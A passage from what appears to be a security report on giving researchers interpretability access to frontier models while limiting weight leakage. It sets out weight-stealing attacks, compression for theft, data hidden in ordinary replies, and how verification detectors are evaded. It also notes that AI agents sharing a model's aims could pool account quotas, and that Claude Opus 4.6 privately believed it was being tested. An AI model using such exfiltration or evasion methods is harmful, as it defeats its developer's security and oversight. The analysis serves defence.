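If tokens from fifty requests go through the model together and only one request involves steering, the plug-in must change only that request's tokens. vLLM records where each request's tokens begin and end, and the plug-in uses this record to find the right ones. The plug-in also copies saved vectors to ordinary memory, compresses them without loss and returns them with the finished reply. A company would need to track tokens correctly for security as well as accuracy, because a mistake could give one researcher the activations from another's prompts.

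The developers measured the slowdown by generating 1,000 replies with a 30-billion-parameter model and saving one layer's vector for every token. The job ran about 20% slower than on vLLM without the plug-in. The same job ran 8.1 times as fast with vLLM-Lens as with hooks in Hugging Face's standard library, 10.6 times as fast as with nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as with TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library.

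Those ratios don't show that fixed menus are inherently faster than submitted code, because the developers had tuned their plug-in on the computers they used for the test, and much of its advantage over the standard library came from vLLM itself. In a preliminary test, an improved version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one processor but took 1.9 times as long on four. The 20% figure is more useful to a company because it compares performance with activation access to that of a fast service without it.

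The plug-in also works on very large models. Running three lie-detection probes on 371 examples took just under two minutes with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two processors, and less than four and a half minutes with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on sixteen. *vLLM-Lens* cites work from 2026 that found awareness of being evaluated in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models, so a researcher may well need to probe a model this large.

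Two other tools from 2026 offer similar access. *vLLM Hook v1* describes a plug-in that lets an operator choose which layers to save or steer in a configuration file. Individual requests can override the steering settings. The plug-in can return saved vectors whole or reduce them to an average or a length. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system for models split across many processors. It saves activations in the same run that generates the text, and can steer several layers at once. According to the paper, earlier systems could not combine these features at normal speed.

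All three tools are for people who already have the weights, so they would protect a company's weights only if the company put them behind its own API. The company would also have to resist requests to add more operations. A researcher who wants to read individual neurons, or the attention patterns that determine how tokens exchange information, needs another reviewed operation for each. The developers of vLLM-Lens report that coding agents can add hooks to it fairly easily, and they are planning a Garcon-style interface, which would make the tool more useful but remove its main security advantage.

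### The argument over hooks

Readers of Shlegeris's October 2025 post on Tinker debated whether a training API could let users read and change activations. One suggested adding hooks for jobs such as training probes, but expected them to add a lot of complexity and thought they might serve only a small part of the research.

The discussion raised two main problems. The first is that each new method makes the API more complicated, and methods that are safe separately may together allow something the company wanted to prevent. The second is that the API slows down if researchers can apply any function to the activations on their own machines, because the server has to stop and wait for the result.

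If the model takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token and each token also requires a 10-millisecond round trip to the researcher's machine, a 300-token reply takes nine seconds instead of six. The experiment also delays every other request in the same batch.

Other participants replied that interpretability researchers rarely need such complicated functions any more. One thought that a large majority of the work on frontier models would be possible if researchers could save and add residual-stream vectors, even at a single layer. The same participant noted that large numbers of saved vectors might reveal some of the weights. In the taxi model, for example, the activation for a one-kilometre ride is 2, which is also the first weight. Another participant had never noticed a slowdown from running simple hooks inside vLLM, and said that nnsight already sent the hooks to the server, so nobody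 had to wait for a distant computer.

This largely answers the objection about speed. The 20% overhead measured for vLLM-Lens is far less than the delay from a round trip for every token. Researchers can already change activations during a run without slowing a shared service very much, if the server does the calculation.

The security objection is harder to answer, since Tinker runs none of its users' code alongside the weights. A defender of hooks argued that researchers need only a few simple operations. They added that nnsight converted hooks into a graph before running them, and that nnsight's engineers saw little risk of anyone slipping in malicious code. But the defender conceded that accepting hooks still gives an attacker far more opportunities than accepting none, and that the added risk might not be worth it.

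NDIF's later releases strengthen that concession. The reassurance depended on the graph, which those releases replaced with ordinary Python because users wanted more freedom. A company would do better to give most researchers the fixed menu and accept submitted code only from the few who can show they need it. Those few would count towards RAND's cap of 100 people.

The share of research that the fixed menu would cover is less certain. The estimate of a significant majority was one person's opinion, and the discussion also included a call for somebody to go through the important techniques one by one.

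### Where the activations go

The fixed menu keeps foreign code off the server, but it produces a lot of data. A token of text takes about four bytes, while its vector at a single layer takes 20 kilobytes, or 5,000 times as much. Saving the vectors from every layer of a 100-layer model would multiply that by 100.

| Vectors saved at one layer | Typical use | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | the small probe described above | 80 megabytes |
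| 1 million | a large probe | 20 gigabytes |
| 500 million | a sparse autoencoder | 10 terabytes |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers use it because single entries are often easier to interpret than single numbers in the vector. Learning a good dictionary takes many vectors, and 500 million is a common number.

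A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The vectors for one autoencoder at one layer would take up 10 terabytes, five times as much. RAND suggests that researchers who run their own code be allowed to take out less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is less than 20 gigabytes for this model. The vectors for one large probe would use up that allowance. A company could set a looser limit for saved activations, but a limit that let 10 terabytes out would not protect a 2-terabyte model.

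Small probes can leave the zone that holds the weights, but the data and analysis for larger projects have to stay near the model. Garcon worked this way for speed. One of its routine jobs was to find the text that activated each neuron most strongly. A hook kept a list of the ten highest values for each neuron and updated it as the model processed up to millions of examples. If a layer has 40,000 neurons and the model processes a million tokens, the full activations would take up 80 gigabytes. At eight bytes per entry, the top-ten lists would take up 3.2 megabytes.

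A company can add calls to the API that run calculations like this. A call that trains a linear probe inside the zone would need to return only the accuracy and the probe's 10,001 parameters, about 20 kilobytes, instead of a million vectors. The company can review such a call once because everybody's linear probes work the same way.

Sparse autoencoders are less standard, and their developers change their training code as often as other researchers do. This code needs the activations but not the weights, so it could run on a separate computer inside the protected zone. The model server would send activations to that computer through a one-way connection. The computer would train the autoencoder on each batch and then discard the batch, and a strict cap would limit how much the researcher could take out. As written, the SL5 draft's ban on unsigned code in a Weight Enclave would rule out this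 setup, so a company following the draft would need an additional zone between the enclave and the outer network.

The finished autoencoder would probably have to stay inside as well. With a dictionary of 100,000 entries for vectors of 10,000 numbers, it has about 2 billion weights, or 4 gigabytes. The researcher could use it through another call that returns each token's active entries and their strengths. If 50 entries are active per token and each takes six bytes to report, the output is 300 bytes per token instead of 20,000, or 300 megabytes for a million tokens.

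## How weights can leak through permitted interfaces, and how output limits bound the loss

Every token, log-probability and activation that leaves the protected zone depends on the model's weights, so a company can leak a little information about them with each answer even if it keeps the weight file completely hidden.

The taxi-fare model, with its weights of 2 and 3, shows how this happens. A fare of 6 for a one-kilometre ride doesn't reveal the weights, since 1 and 6 would give the same fare. The activation of 2 reveals only the first weight. But anyone who can request both numbers can divide 6 by 2 to get the second weight, and then has the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack: someone combines individually authorised operations to extract data that none of them was meant to release. They note that current AI processors have no mechanism to prevent it,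 but see promise in two remedies. A processor could check the sequence of tasks as well as each single task, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Or the company could permit only larger, fused programs that it has verified not to leak data, alone or in combination.

### What a loss can reveal

RAND warns about operations that let users look up a weight by its position or get the value of any loss they supply. The warning seems to apply to Tinker's custom losses as well.

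The danger arises when the formula can refer to the weights. A custom loss in Tinker uses only log-probabilities that the server has already sent to the researcher, so calculating the loss gives her no further information about the weights. A company that copies this arrangement avoids the problem in RAND's example, but it still has to work out what the log-probabilities themselves reveal.

Training also gives a researcher more information about the weights than sampling does. Each step changes the weights by an amount that depends on their current values, and she can compare the outputs before and after. RAND therefore wants the sealed device it imagines at SL5 to restrict the loss function and other settings enough that nobody could extract the weights with the number of requests the device would handle in its lifetime.

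Such extraction works on very small networks. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 result that anyone who can compute the gradients of a certain two-layer network can copy it almost exactly. Later methods copied somewhat deeper networks from their outputs alone. None of these methods works on a production language model, which is far larger, accepts only tokens as input and contains components they cannot handle.

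### Counting the equations

Many steps in a model multiply an input vector x by a grid of weights W to give an output vector, y = Wx. As many input-output pairs as x has entries are enough to determine all of W, provided the inputs are linearly independent. For example, if the rows of W are (2, 1) and (0, 3), the input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 0), which is the first column of W, and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3), the second column. Any two inputs would work if neither is a multiple of the other, because together they give four equations for the four unknown weights.

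The output vectors in those pairs contain as many numbers as W. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights. Determining them takes 10,000 output vectors of 10,000 numbers each, which is also 100 million numbers, or 200 megabytes at two bytes per number.

Real transformers are harder to solve than this because non-linear steps separate the layers, and a researcher rarely sees the exact input and output of one grid. A cleverer method might get around that, but no method can extract more information from the answers than they contain. If 10 gigabytes leave the zone, a thief has at most 10 gigabytes of information about the weights. Limiting output therefore bounds the loss even from attacks the company didn't foresee. But a usable copy of the model may need far fewer bytes than the company's own file.

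### One layer of a commercial model

Carlini and colleagues showed that ordinary customers could recover weights from commercial language models. They targeted the last layer, which turns the model's final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The vector is much shorter than the list of scores. If it has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 2,000 independent ways, whatever the prompt. An attacker with enough lists of scores can therefore work out the vector's length, which is the model's width, and the layer's weights, except for an unknown change of coordinates. The same ambiguity arises in the taxi model, where weights of 20 and 0.3 give the same fares as 2 and 3.

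With OpenAI's permission, the team tested five of its models. It found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. Recovering the whole last layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The team recovered only the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 and kept them secret at OpenAI's request. It estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI confirmed all five widths were correct.

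Two seemingly harmless options in the customers' interface made this possible. One returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. The other, called logit bias, let the customer raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the team told them, making the attack harder or more expensive. One defence Carlini and colleagues suggest is to forbid requests that use both options at once, since the attack costs ten times as much with only one of them. A provider could also add noise to the scores, which makes them less useful, or replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. It could also pad the last layer with fake dimensions so that the model looks wider than it is.

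The stolen layer is a small part of a large model. In a trillion-weight model with a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, it has a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing this one. The only later advance found on this subject is modest. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how the shape of the recovered vectors can expose a narrow non-linear step beneath the last layer. This reveals something about the architecture, but not the deeper layer's weights.

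A research interface may return more information than a public one. RAND suggests that a certified sampling operation could return logits, the raw scores for the whole vocabulary. For the model just described, the scores for 10,000 tokens fill 2 gigabytes, the same as the last layer's billion weights at two bytes each. An output limit of 10 gigabytes a year would not stop anyone from collecting these scores. The limit bounds how much of a model gets out but not which part, so a company that considers a particular part sensitive has to protect it by restricting the operations.

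### What RAND's limits add up to

RAND proposes several kinds of output limits, which differ greatly in strictness. For a server on which researchers run their own code, its example is to keep total output per year below 1% of the size of the weights, which is 10 gigabytes for a model with 1 terabyte of weights. It also suggests limiting such a server to 400 kilobytes an hour, which comes to 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35% of the size of that model's weights.

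RAND describes the hourly limit of 400 kilobytes as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second. RAND probably meant "bytes" rather than "bits". A company that built a 100-bit-per-second link would give its researchers about a ninth of the intended capacity.

The next suggestion is to give approved researchers a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. This does not fit the 1% example. One account could take out 12 gigabytes a year, which is more than 1% of the model, and all 50 could take out 600 gigabytes, or 60%. At SL4, RAND limits the combined output of all connections to, for example, 5% a year, or 50 gigabytes, which is a twelfth of what the 50 quotas would allow.

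A stolen copy can also be smaller than the original. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is stored in 4 bits. If the terabyte holds 500 billion weights at 16 bits each, a 4-bit copy takes 250 gigabytes. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", so stealing even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. To allow for these and future reductions, RAND advises companies to assume the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size, here 100 gigabytes. The table shows how long a full copy would take if a thief used the entire output allowance.

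| Output limit | Per year | Full copy, 1 TB | 4-bit copy, 250 GB | Tenfold discount, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |
| 1% of the weights a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |
| 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |

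The monthly quota makes more sense as protection against a single dishonest employee. Working alone, she would need more than eight years to extract the 100-gigabyte copy, and the model would be obsolete by then. But an attacker who has taken over the server's software, or many employees' computers, can use all the quotas together. AI agents working under many researchers' accounts could do the same if they are copies of one model and share its aims. A company should therefore set the total quota first, then divide it among the accounts.

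This limit leaves each researcher with little output. If 50 people share 10 gigabytes a year, each gets about 17 megabytes a month. The invented researcher who studies why models abandon correct answers took out 2.4 megabytes to read 2,000 replies, so she could run that test seven times a month. Her small probe, which needed 80 megabytes of saved activations, would use almost five months' allowance. If the company applies the 1% to the discounted size of 100 gigabytes, her share drops to 1.7 megabytes a month, which is too little for one full set of replies.

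RAND's limit for SL5 allows up to 50 gigabytes a month, again 600 gigabytes a year, to leave the completely isolated network, which looks loose by comparison. But several people must review and approve each removal, removals are supposed to be rare, and the data travels on devices that hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. Security under this arrangement depends much more on the reviewers than on the size of the limit.

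None of these limits stops a competitor from distilling the model, that is, training its own model on the original's answers. Ten gigabytes of text is about 2.5 billion tokens, which is a large fine-tuning set. Distillation is less serious than stealing the weights because imitations usually perform much worse than the original, but a limit that keeps 99% of the weights inside gives no comparable protection against distillation.

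### A limit built into the hardware

A program that counts outgoing bytes gives no protection once an attacker controls it. At SL4, RAND therefore puts the limit into the hardware, for instance with low-capacity cables, as Thiergart and colleagues do at the boundary of each Weight Enclave.

Spread evenly over a year, 50 gigabytes is 12.7 kilobits per second, slower than a telephone modem of the mid-1990s. If nobody else used the line, the researcher's 2.4 megabytes of replies would take 25 minutes to arrive, and her 80 megabytes of activations would take 14 hours. A slow cable also wastes capacity at night and on weekends, because unused capacity doesn't carry over. A monthly quota lets people use their share when they need it, but enforcing it in hardware requires a device that counts bytes reliably and can shut off the line.

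The draft assumes that a covered model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. That condition is easy to satisfy for a few dozen people reading text, but much harder for a company whose AI research is almost fully automated, which the draft calls a primary use of SL5. If 1,000 copies of a covered model in the enclave each write 50 tokens per second day and night, at four bytes per token, they produce 6.3 terabytes a year, more than six times the weights of a 1-terabyte model.

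The design therefore depends on the draft's ways of saving bandwidth. If nine tenths of those tokens are reasoning that the model writes before it answers, removing that reasoning in the enclave cuts the flow to 630 gigabytes. Sending out short experiment plans for weaker models to carry out would cut it further. But people outside could then no longer read the reasoning, which is often what safety researchers want to study. They would have to do their analysis inside the enclave too. The draft allows for this by letting systems that need large volumes of data move into the enclave, where they use no boundary bandwidth.

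Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for larger transfers. These transfers bypass the cap, and one shipment of drives can hold an entire model. Encryption protects the data if a drive is lost, but people still have to guard the keys and the courier. A company should also check that its limit works. RAND recommends running software inside the protected setup that keeps trying to reach the internet, and having a team look for ways out by hand.

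### Smaller copies of the weights

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a thief could shrink the weights by more than the factor of ten that RAND allowed for. Ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, but a thief can repair the copy afterwards. The team compressed two small open models so heavily that they needed further training to work again, then tested the repaired models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

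The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.5% before compression. Stored at 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of the usual 16, it recovered to 54.9% after repair training on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of what its developer had used to train it. At 0.58 bits it reached only 48.4%. A model with random weights and the same repair training scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed copy. A model with 7 billion parameters lost much more, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits, but its repair training used only a twentieth as many tokens.

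Brown and colleagues estimate that weights could be compressed 16 to 100 times and suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might shrink 160-fold. The evidence for the higher figures is weaker. For the Llama model, the team measured only how close the compressed weights were to the originals and never tested the compressed model. Exam scores from one small model support compression of about 14 times with little damage. Larger models did seem easier to compress when judged by how close the weights stayed to the originals, so a company should not assume that its frontier model would be harder.

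At 1.15 bits per weight, the 1-terabyte model shrinks to 72 gigabytes. A thief could extract it in 17 months instead of 20 years under the 5% limit, or in six weeks using all 50 monthly quotas. If hundredfold compression turned out to be possible, the copy would be 10 gigabytes. Stealing it would take a year under the 1% limit or six days using all 50 quotas, and it would fit on one of the devices that RAND allows out of the isolated network at SL5.

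Brown and colleagues also calculated how long a theft through a public chat service would take:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

T is the number of days. M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction of it that remains after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights, they assume 240,000 bits of text per user per day, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. The theft then takes 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with the 32-fold compression they assume.

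Compression changes the thief's chance of escaping detection even more. If the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief gets away with the uncompressed model about once in 400 attempts, and with the compressed one about five times in six. The size of the copy matters so much because a larger copy takes more days to steal, and the thief has to stay hidden on all of them. The 0.1% figure is an assumption, and the real daily chance would probably rise with the volume of the theft.

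The team tried three defences that alter the weights. Training a model to resist compression made the copy only 3 to 10% more costly. The second defence, proposed by Shlegeris, changes the weights regularly without changing the model's behaviour. It is meant to stop a thief from combining pieces stolen at different times, but the team found a calculation that reverses much of the change. The third was a hidden mark recording where and when the company had stored a copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived moderate fine-tuning, though nobody tried to remove it deliberately. The mark would help the company find out which server stolen weights came from, but it can't prevent the theft.

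### Smaller outputs

The company can compress too. The better a language model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to record that text. The sender and receiver run the same small model, and the sender transmits only the information that the model couldn't predict. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used this method to reduce chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, and to 9% with adapters trained on each topic. They count about 17 bits for an uncompressed token, so 9% is about 1.5 bits per token.

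The researcher's 2,000 replies then take up a little over 0.1 megabytes instead of 2.4. Her strictest allowance, 1.7 megabytes a month, was too small for one set of replies and is now enough for about fifteen. The 1,000 automated researchers, who still sent out 630 gigabytes a year after removing their reasoning, would send about 30. That is 3% of the full weights, which is within the 5% limit, but it is more than 40% of the 72-gigabyte copy. Compressing text about twentyfold roughly offsets compressing the weights fourteenfold. A company that compresses its outputs and tightens its limit to match is therefore about as safe as it thought it was before either discovery, but one that keeps the old limit is less safe than it thought.

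The receiver recovers every word exactly, so this method suits research. But it is fragile because the two copies of the small model must produce identical numbers, and slight differences in rounding between machines can garble everything that follows. The compressing program also has to run inside the protected zone, where someone must review it.

Stronger compression methods change the text. Asking the model to rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible reduced mathematics answers to 3–4% of their original size. The shortened answers are fine for a customer who wants the answer, but useless to a researcher studying how the model phrases things.

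The most extreme version sends only ten bits. Haiku, a small Claude model, tries a problem, sends the larger model Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revises it. Rinberg and colleagues report that, of the problems Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, this fixed 23 to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on harder ones. They propose having the most capable model answer only such questions while a weaker model outside writes all the text.

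Haiku achieved most of that gain without Opus. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own ten questions and then fixed 19.1% of its errors on school mathematics problems, compared with 23.3% with Opus's help. On a very hard exam the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%, and on competition mathematics Haiku did better alone. Opus also saw the correct solution while answering, which it would not in a real system. The results show how little data some corrections need, but a company could not yet replace a frontier model's written answers with ten bits.

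### Data hidden in ordinary replies

An output limit of 50 gigabytes a year can't apply to a copy of the model that serves the public. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users, and at that scale text alone comes to 3 terabytes a day. An attacker who has taken over the server could hide stolen data in that text by choosing between words that all look natural. For such copies, the company has to limit how much hidden data the replies can carry.

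*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking replies by repeating them. A model picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the seed, a second, trusted server can work out which token the first server should have chosen. Checking takes less compute than writing the reply, because the trusted server can process all the reply's tokens at once and needs to check only a random sample.

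The two servers sometimes choose different tokens even when neither has been compromised. Rounding errors depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers, and they can change which token is chosen when two score almost equally. In the team's experiments, this left more than one possible choice for about 2% of tokens. An attacker who wants to remain unnoticed can hide data only where the checker would accept more than one token. A choice between two acceptable tokens can carry one bit.

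On a model with 30 billion parameters, this check cut the capacity for hidden data to less than 0.5% of the original, slowing theft of the weights by a factor of more than 200. In the team's example, a server sends a terabyte of replies a day, so an attacker could move a 1-terabyte model in about one day without the check but would need more than 200 days with it. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that the slowdown falls to a factor of between 60 and 118 when the attacker also chooses the prompts.

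Compression shortens these times again. At a 200-fold slowdown, a thief can extract 5 gigabytes of hidden data per day and complete the 72-gigabyte copy in two weeks. But this assumes the thief receives every reply the server sends. If the thief controls only 0.2% of the users, as Brown and colleagues assume, the same copy takes about 20 years, or six at Kezins's lowest slowdown. Preventing people from opening thousands of fake accounts or collecting other users' replies therefore matters at least as much as improving the checker.

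The check also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, which the 2025 work left to each company. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the obvious rule, an alarm at the first token that the checker classed as dangerous. Over series of 250 replies, it raised false alarms for nearly every honest server. It also missed every attack by someone who didn't know the random numbers.

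Their own method works like a series of bets that the server is dishonest. Suppose that 10% of honest replies contain a suspicious mismatch. The evidence against the server starts at 1, and the checker multiplies it by 2.8 after a suspicious reply and by 0.8 after a clean one. For an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If half the replies are suspicious, the evidence reaches 283 after fourteen replies, which is above the alarm threshold of 200. By a theorem from 1939, an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that threshold, however long the checks continue. The 10% is an estimate, and allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in it brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1%.

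This test caught every attack by someone without the random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knew them could imitate honest rounding errors much better. On two of the four models tried, the test almost never caught such an attacker within 250 replies, even at the highest leak rate tried, about 0.03 bits per token on the larger of the two. With a terabyte of text going out each day, that rate would leak nearly a gigabyte of hidden data a day. The 72-gigabyte copy would take 76 days if the thief received all the text. A longer series of checks might catch such a leak, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues did not test one. They also note that a slow leak is enough to steal something small, such as a password.

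All these checks cover only the words of a reply. Data can also leave through the timing of messages or unused fields in network traffic, and the 2025 proposal assumes these channels are closed. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that would close these channels and record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor could check it later. They designed it for international agreements on AI and have not yet built it.

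Repeating a computation on a trusted server also helps protect a research interface, because it shows whether the original results contain anything extra. It doesn't stop a researcher from collecting the answers to permitted requests, since the trusted server would give the same answers. To limit that leak, the company relies on restricting which operations it permits and how much total output it releases.

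## Which research needs the weights themselves

Restricting the permitted operations also restricts the research people can do. Most of the debate about this limitation concerns mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Researchers in that field often say they need weight access. This can mean that a program has to compute something from the weights, that it has to change them, or that the researcher wants to take a copy away.

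In the taxi-fare model, multiplying the weights 2 and 3 gives a fare of 6 per kilometre, and replacing the 3 with 2.5 corrects it to 5. A program inside the protected zone can do both and report only the new fare, so the weights never have to leave the zone. Customers of fine-tuning services already change weights thousands of times without seeing them. The only thing a well-built zone prevents is taking a copy of the weights.

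The distinction is less clear when a computation returns a lot of data, because a program that looks up the first weight is also computing something from the weights. So for each method, the company has to know which calculations must run inside the zone and how much of the result the researcher needs to see.

### What researchers used in 2023

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) is the best-known attempt to match research areas to kinds of access. These areas include alignment, which means making models behave as their users want, and robustness, which means making them cope with unusual or hostile inputs. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers and recorded how 66 safety papers had used models.

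| Research area | Papers | Used only an API | Access the area relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | sampling, sometimes fine-tuning, information about the model |
| Alignment | 19 | 0 | fine-tuning, families of related models |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | fine-tuning, output probabilities, gradients |
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | reading and changing both weights and activations |

These figures are a better guide to the access researchers usually use than to the access they need. In 32 of the 66 papers, the researchers or their employer had built the model, so they had no reason to find out whether less access would have been enough. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can switch off part of a model without knowing the values she is overwriting, and can train a probe without seeing the activations it learns from.

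The interviewees disagreed about whether interpretability could ever work through an API. One said the field currently needed "full code access to the model", though that might change. Another thought researchers could already map which parts of a model mattered for an answer without seeing any of the numbers. A more pessimistic researcher replied that even such a map would reveal how many components the model has and how large they are.

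### Methods that need only activations

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders need only the operations that save and add activations. But researchers have to train sparse autoencoders near the model, because the training uses so many activations.

Researchers can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning this way. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether someone who knew nothing about the fine-tuning data could work out what a model had learned. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random texts and saved the middle layer's vectors for the first five tokens of each text. Then they subtracted one model's vectors from the other's and averaged the differences across texts at each token position. Averaging removes most of what varies between texts and leaves what fine-tuning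 adds to all of them.

The team interpreted these differences by inserting them into a short, meaningless prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted next. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, the difference vector produced tokens such as "cat" and "kitty". The team also added the vectors while the model answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the same model began writing about cat coffee.

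The team gave these activation results to an AI agent running on GPT-5 and had it guess the purpose of the fine-tuning for 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The agent could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but saw no activation results. The first agent gave detailed answers, scoring at least 4 out of 5, for 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%.

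If each vector has 10,000 two-byte numbers, saving everything would send about 2 gigabytes out of the zone. If the server subtracts and averages the vectors itself, it has to return only five vectors, or 100 kilobytes.

In a follow-up experiment, Minder and colleagues tested whether the difference vector affected behaviour by running both models side by side and replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the vector reflected a kind of overfitting. A company could add this further operation to its menu without letting anyone read the weights.

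The method would probably work much less well on a frontier model's normal training. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no trace. When the team mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5.

Some methods that seem to need only activations also depend on the weights. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second to reconstruct the vector from that description. A more accurate reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the vector. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

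Both language models start as copies of the model under study. The company therefore has to copy the frontier weights inside the zone, train the copies, and protect them as carefully as the original. The researcher needs only the descriptions, which are text.

### Methods that need gradients

Attribution estimates how much each activation contributed to an output. In the taxi model, the fare is 3 times the activation, so the gradient of the fare with respect to the activation is 3. Multiplying that by the activation's value of 2 gives 6, which is how much the fare would fall if the activation dropped to zero. The result is exact here because the model only multiplies, but approximate in a real model.

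With attribution, a researcher can estimate what each of 40,000 neurons in a layer contributes using one forward pass and one backward pass. Measuring the contributions directly would require running the model 40,000 times, switching off a different neuron each time.

The server uses the weights for the backward pass, and the researcher only needs to see the scores. A fine-tuning server already runs backward passes, so a company would have to write a new operation but not use a new kind of machine. It should be careful about returning raw gradients, because they can reveal weights. In the taxi model, the gradient of 3 is also the second weight, whereas the attribution score of 6 could come from many pairs of weights.

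A circuit graph extends attribution from single activations to the links between them, showing which parts of a model influenced which others in producing an answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such graphs from neurons and found that about 100 neurons could control a model's behaviour on one task. A graph of 100 neurons has at most 4,950 links, so at ten bytes per link it takes up at most about 50 kilobytes.

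The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses gradients to find which concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the method averages gradients over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards those whose gradients are too noisy. If each map is a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of two-byte numbers, it takes up 200 megabytes, or 20 gigabytes for 100 layers. The company could keep the maps inside the zone and return the words they produce.

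*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a post about giving outside auditors secure access to models, calls interpretability work "almost impossible without gradient access". This is fair for circuit research, which an interface limited to saving and adding activations would exclude entirely, but probes, steering and the comparison of fine-tuned models all work without gradients.

### Methods that compute with the weights

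A transformer layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector, which is a column in one of the layer's weight matrices, and adds the result to the residual stream. If a neuron's activation is 2 and its column is (0, 0.4, −0.1), it adds (0, 0.8, −0.2).

Most earlier work described neurons by the texts that activate them, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add. One neuron in an open Llama model adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

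The weights matter to this work because a researcher can see from a neuron's column what the neuron can add to the layer's output. A reviewed program could read the column inside the zone and return the ten tokens it promotes most. The researcher could also recover the column if the interface lets her set neurons. She would save the layer's output with the neuron set to 0 and again with it set to 1, then subtract the first from the second. In the usual design, the difference is exactly the column. Repeating this for 40,000 neurons would yield 400 million weights, or 800 megabytes. A company that lets people set individual neurons should therefore treat the results as weight data when it counts output.

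In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for safety work. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and built auditing methods that use the weights to find trained-in behaviour. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

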